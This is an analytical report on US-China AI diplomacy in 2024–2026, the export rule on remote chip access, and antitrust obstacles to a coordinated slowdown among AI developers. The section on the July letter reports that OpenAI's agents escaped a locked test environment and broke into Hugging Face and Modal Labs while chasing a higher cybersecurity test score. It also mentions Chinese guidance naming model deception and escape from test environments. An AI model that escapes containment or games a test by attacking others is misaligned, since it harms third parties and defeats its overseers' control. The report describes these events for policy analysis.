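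Mazarr wants data centres that can survive an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep them fairly vulnerable. Mueller's strategy of protection can therefore defeat a policy that depends on sabotage. The safer approach depends largely on how suddenly power will shift. If progress is gradual, a protected country can wait to see what its rival does. If one project could bring lasting dominance within months, protecting that project would also protect an attempt to dominate. Mazarr's pledges would be easy to make, but they are least believable in the second case, because a state would then have the strongest reason to break them.

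The case for keeping a lead does not depend on a rival's promises. A country that is ahead suffers less if an agreement fails, and Aschenbrenner argued that it also has more room for safety work and a stronger position in negotiations. There is also some evidence for doubting that China would stop. Critics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, point out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If the United States paused alone, it might give up its lead and get nothing in return.

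Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China, but distinguish this from a race to superintelligence. The United States could keep investing in chips, useful applications and network security while offering to limit the largest training runs. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because the same data centres serve both purposes and China would have to judge which one the United States intended. A lead is more likely to help negotiations if the United States says, while it is still ahead, what limits it would accept, and lets China check that it keeps to them.

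## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They had announced no limits on AI development and no inspections. The two governments describe some of the agreements differently.

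### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both governments called the meeting constructive but issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on chip exports.

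The two sides seem to have joined the talks for different reasons. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's North America department, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical talks on AI, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship. If so, the meeting itself gave Beijing much of what it wanted, and its attendance is weak evidence that it worries about AI.

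After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House stated that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The United States had spent months pressing a reluctant China to discuss nuclear arms, so even one sentence on the subject was a small concession.

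Neither country can check whether the other is keeping to the Lima statement, but this may not matter much, because a government gains little by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons and has good reasons of its own not to. The statement is also narrow. It still allows an AI system to look for incoming missiles and recommend a launch, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation.

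### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI for two years. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in both countries (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

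The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but American officials confirmed it in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead, and said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

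Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Officials met on the weekend of 19–20 September, about 18 weeks after the summit, for what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the first AI dialogue. They met alongside trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi visited Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. The White House added that the two sides would meet again for the dialogue by November and that both would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But in November the Chinese state news agency was still reporting Xi's remarks on "artificial intelligence". More importantly, Berkowitz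 (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents the channel covers or what each side would have to report.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had given a reason for such a channel in May. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Suppose an American company loses control of a program that then breaks into Chinese hospital networks. Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so Beijing would have little reason to believe the explanation alone. The explanation would be more credible if Washington also sent the technical details needed to block the program, because an attacker would not want to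 reveal them.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent outlined Washington's aims for the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

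Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing Xinhua. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

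The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes an agreement about the armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. A Chinese official could therefore say later that Xi had only stated a general principle, and this would not contradict the ministry's account.

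Bessent's statement also contains two different rules, one requiring humans to take part in *any* military decision and the other covering only *major* actions. The first would bar a ship's computer from firing at incoming missiles without approval, but the second probably wouldn't. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

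A rule on military AI in general would also be harder to keep than the one on nuclear weapons. Armies gain speed by letting machines choose and attack targets, so each side has a motive to automate and to suspect the other of doing so. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Frudd also reports that, at a press conference on 20 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said that "whoever wins SI wins". The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for comment on the agreement.

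| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What only one reports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks on AI | Each side's own complaints | Only that the meeting took place |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | Nothing inside either command system |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI would follow | US: a focus on non-state actors | Talks took place in September |
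| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | US: the term "super intelligence" | Little, unless a government reveals that it has used the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | US: humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Nothing so far |

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced chips, but they had been able to use them over the internet from data centres in places such as Malaysia.

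A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export controls (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It is also equivalent to roughly 760 of the older H100s that researchers use as a yardstick. If each H100 performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimates for hidden sites, they would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years to complete one of 10<sup>26</sup>. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a modest service,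 but not enough to train the largest systems in a reasonable time.

The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them out in this way. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get approval to continue. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for many American companies. Suppliers must keep records of checks on a data centre's customers. For now, these records only help the United States enforce its own limits, though they could one day help monitors enforce an agreement.

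The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports these estimates and adds that the rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces it. By comparison, American permission to buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip seems to matter little to Beijing at present, and Bessent observed that China had ordered few of them.

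China had already protested in June, a few weeks after the Beijing summit, when the US Commerce Department tightened other chip rules. It responded more sharply to the new rule in November. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

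Yet on 24 November China extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip makers and arms manufacturers need these metals, and China could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient but still had many options.

Since Geneva, Washington has treated talks on AI risk and controls on chips as separate matters, while Beijing has raised them together. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks, was also one of the two bodies that directed the Commerce Department to write the rule. The same officials could in principle have offered China access to rented chips in return for a concession such as notice of large training runs. Neither side has announced such an offer.

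### What each side suspects

American critics of the dialogue doubt that China would keep its word. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and that China had already rejected a slowdown (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). He has a point about algorithms and small hidden sites, but monitors could probably check very large training runs at declared sites. His objection is also a weak argument against the channel, because a government risks little by listening to a warning.

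The senators Semafor interviewed did not divide along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, thought they would probably lead to the theft of American technology. The risk of theft is a stronger argument against exchanging test methods than against exchanging warnings. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought Beijing was using the improved relationship to buy time and head off new export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026).

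Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that Washington should keep talking to China because talks are how it learns where China is going with AI. She added that Americans who cut themselves off could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Coe and Vaynman found a more serious form of this problem in arms inspections, where the inspected state fears what else the inspectors will learn.

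Chinese experts worry about who will write the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. Bessent's remark the same day about exporting American values came close to describing such a framework. Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, including cloud services, and six months later Washington restricted cloud services. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing's aim as an equal seat in setting standards. Such a seat matters beyond prestige because, in Powell's models, a weaker party with a real say over later terms has less reason to fight now.

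Other Chinese experts proposed steps for the two governments. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and suggested agreeing on red lines and bringing Britain, France and Russia into the Lima statement. Xiao considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favoured technical exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that these experts do not speak for the government.

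Each government also fears that the other will use advanced American AI models against it. American officials have restricted access to the most advanced of these models, partly because they suspect that Chinese users could attack American infrastructure with them. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use the same models against Chinese networks, and Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models (MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Each precaution is reasonable on its own, but it looks to the other side like preparation for a conflict.

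Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the dangers of AI seriously for their own reasons. A Chinese government committee has published guidance for developers that names the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, escaping from test environments and improving themselves (The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*). Because this guidance is for Chinese developers, it is probably better evidence of official concern than a statement at a summit. But it is not binding, so the government gave up little by publishing it.

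### Cheap and costly steps

Most of what the two governments have said about AI reveals little about their intentions, because a government that intended to race for superintelligence could attend the dialogue, endorse human control and praise the channel just as easily as one that wanted to slow down. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but that it did insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). His statement came two weeks after the chip rule, so it probably reassured few people in Beijing.

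The channel was easy to announce, but using it could hurt a government, because reporting its own accident reveals a weakness. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington wants to cooperate, and that a cooperative Washington would report a serious accident 60 percent of the time, while a hostile Washington would report it 20 percent of the time. A report should then raise Beijing's estimate to 67 percent. But if serious accidents happen in only one quarter out of five, a quarter with no report should lower the estimate only from 40 to 38 percent, because the likeliest explanation is that there was no accident to report. The two governments will therefore learn little about each other's intentions from the channel until a serious accident happens. They could learn sooner by exchanging the results of safety tests, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging best practices for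 testing, which would reveal less.

The chip rule put more at risk than any other American step. It could lose American companies and their foreign customers a good deal of business, and it endangered a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will accept losses to slow Chinese AI. But it could not tell whether Washington wanted a safe margin or lasting dominance, since either aim would justify the rule. Even the evidence about Washington's priorities is mixed, because Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a controversy about alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia. China calls the allegation a smear.

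China gave up a convenient way to retaliate when it extended the pause on its metal restrictions. Washington could infer that Beijing values the truce now, but not what Beijing would do with more power. Xi wants calm until a leadership congress in 2027, and Chinese companies need time to develop their own chips. Bessent thinks those companies are many years behind. If he is right, a long truce favours the United States, although Beijing evidently expects to benefit too.

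Military officials have made slower but more practical progress on preventing accidents. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November, and another, on dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries were drafting a memorandum on accident prevention, although disagreements within the American government had slowed it. Both sides can see when ships or aircraft come too close, so each can tell whether the other's behaviour has changed, but an AI system may come close to causing a disaster without anyone except its developer knowing.

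Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, due to start in Miami on 14 December. On 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented "in some way", according to *Τραμπ*, a Greek news report on myportal.gr. If they do meet, they could publish one sentence on military AI with the same meaning in English and Chinese. That would still be easy to sign, but would at least settle whether Beijing accepts the rule that Bessent announced.

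## Can competing AI companies negotiate restraint with each other?

The American government could enforce an agreement between the largest American AI developers, while no higher authority could enforce one between the United States and China. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed a lawful contract, either could sue the other for breaking it. But American antitrust law may treat an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy against customers, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

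Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to one. A contract that fined a company 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both. Now suppose that signing the contract also creates a one-in-four chance of losing an antitrust case and paying 10 in damages. Slowing down together would then be worth only 0.5 on average to each company, less than the 1 it would gain if both raced without a contract, so both would rather race. Permission to talk would remove the legal risk, but without an enforceable contract each company would still gain by racing.

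Companies also find it harder than states to keep secrets from each other. California, where most of these developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete clauses, so engineers take what they know about one company's plans to the next. A secret breakout is therefore more likely to be discovered, but a lead also disappears faster, which gives the leader less time to be careful.

Some companies own stakes in their competitors. Google's parent, for example, owns part of Anthropic, so it would earn something even if Anthropic beat it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, giving the loser a share of the benefits makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

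### What does competition law allow?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two tests courts use. Competitors who simply agree to fix prices or cut output break the law automatically, whatever their reasons. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. An agreement to slow down could count as a cut in output, because the companies would be promising to offer customers less, or to offer it later. A court would view a plan to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

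Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that this competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court rejected the defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who say that racing is unsafe are making nearly the same argument.

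Some lawyers think the companies have a better case. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own problem by presenting the slowdown as the goal. They could have proposed common safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a side effect. A court might still ask whether the protocols required the delay.

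American officials have been more welcoming to cooperation on safety than to an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also alluded to a 2014 statement by the two federal competition agencies that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

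The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it would sue. A favourable answer would not stop customers from suing or bind the European Commission. The Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could face similar penalties if a common safety standard became the most that any of them would do.

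The safest legal route is probably a government rule that applies to every developer. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Informal approval from officials protects them much less. In 1940 the Court said that oil companies would have no immunity for fixing prices even if officials had known about the scheme and tolerated it.

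### Promises that depended on rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

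If OpenAI had stepped aside, the leading project would have had more time for safety tests. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the project was careful enough and close enough to succeeding. The clause also applied only if the other project was ahead. If three companies each expect to be the first to build AGI, and to do it within two years, none of them has to step aside. Even so, OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

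*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April, left the clause out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June, so the promise's status is unclear. The new principles say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. They name no trigger, so critics would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken them than to argue that a rival's progress had triggered the old clause.

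Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's new condition, that it will pause only when well ahead, openly reflects the pressure on a company in a close race. But it cannot form the basis of an agreement, because two companies cannot both be well ahead of each other. They could both pause if each promised to do so when the other did. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that developers have most reason to cut corners.

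Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated more successfully on testing. In the summer of 2025, each ran safety tests on the other's released systems with some safeguards switched off, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own systems to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's systems refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own systems answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company ran the tests itself, so it did not have to trust the other's results. But the systems had already been released, so the exercise is little evidence of whether the companies would show each other an unreleased system that was months ahead.

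### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training, which it could do without an exemption because it was acting alone. According to Axios, Altman said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. The pause delayed OpenAI's work, but by early September it had begun to release Astra, the system it had been developing.

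On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

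Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. It did not commit anyone to slow down, and employees risked little by signing a text that their employer supported. Still, so many signatures from competing companies are reasonable evidence that the worry is not just one company's marketing.

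Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight summarises its three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a system that could break into software on its own might have to pass safety tests before its developer could proceed. The companies might also limit the computing power they used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, coordination would extend to other countries, including undemocratic ones, with inspections.

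*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Their agreement on the first step means more than that on the second, because a company can let evaluators in whether or not its rivals do.

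Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their systems because customers will never buy a dangerous product. Europe's top competition official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Market pressure probably leads developers to fix faults that customers notice. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else, as it did in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies.

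On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the essay and the replies to it formed an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. To win, they must prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for a rival's essay may not be enough. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies broke the law, but the suit shows that even talking about a joint slowdown can bring legal costs.

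Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may help explain why Meta could sign it.

### What have the companies carried out?

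Anthropic has made the most visible progress. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly question a removal without revealing the removed information.

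Other evaluators have less freedom. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised an arrangement but not yet put it in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

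In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Amodei compared the evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks, but unlike those officials, who have legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

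Embedded evaluators could still help with a later agreement. An organisation working inside two companies could tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit on training compute, without revealing either company's plans. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, and the companies would not have to exchange commercially sensitive information directly. The limit itself would still need legal approval.

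| Commitment | Did it depend on rivals? | Who could check it? | What would a company lose by breaking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause, 2018 | Yes, on a careful rival getting close to AGI first | OpenAI judged the trigger itself | Some of its reputation |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Yes, on the size of its lead | Outsiders can compare released systems only | Little, because it promises less than before |
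| Exchange of safety tests, 2025 | Yes, each tested the other | Both companies | Future access to the other's tests |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | It asked for government help | It contained no promise to check | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, from October 2026 | Anthropic's did not; OpenAI pledged to match it | METR, at Anthropic | Public trust, since METR could report its removal |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies signed together | Auditors or evaluators that the companies choose | Goodwill in Washington, but no legal penalty |

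The companies have gone furthest with testing and outside access, where they lose little market share, but they have not announced a joint limit on development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection.

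### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics say the leading companies are requesting an antitrust exemption to protect their position. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

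A slowdown could be profitable for the leading company. Suppose a company earns 10 a month more in first place than in second, and expects a rival to overtake it in six months. A six-month pause that binds every company would delay this and earn the leader an extra 60, even if it made nobody safer. A company that cared only about profit would therefore call for the same pause as one that feared a catastrophe. Bergmayer suggests another commercial motive, that companies may want to look cautious before selling shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer.

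The warning could be true even if the motive behind it is commercial, and the critics have interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies that want the exemption. The terms of a slowdown would say more about those companies' motives than the call for one. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would resist limits that applied to the largest developers and let smaller ones catch up, and it would resist an end date it could not extend. The scope of the exemption also matters. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. If he is right, the companies would need one only for an agreement on pace or output, which is the kind most likely to raise profits.

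### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between American companies could give them more time for safety work, even though it would not bind Chinese companies. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, it can spend at most two months on extra safety work before it loses first place. If all the American developers slow down together, they can spend up to eight months before a Chinese company overtakes them.

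The real figure depends partly on how much Chinese developers copy from American ones, as it does in Gan's model of a pause. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Amodei's call in the summer for a "crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", in which a developer trains its system on the answers a rival's system gives. Amodei also warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States.

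These concerns make the second and third steps of his plan hard to combine. American companies will accept a slowdown more readily if they expect to stay ahead of China, but Beijing has little reason to join an arrangement designed to keep it behind. If a pause lasts only as long as the American lead allows, a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a way to protect that lead. The plan would be easier to believe if the companies said in advance which limits they would keep once Chinese developers had caught up and accepted the same ones.
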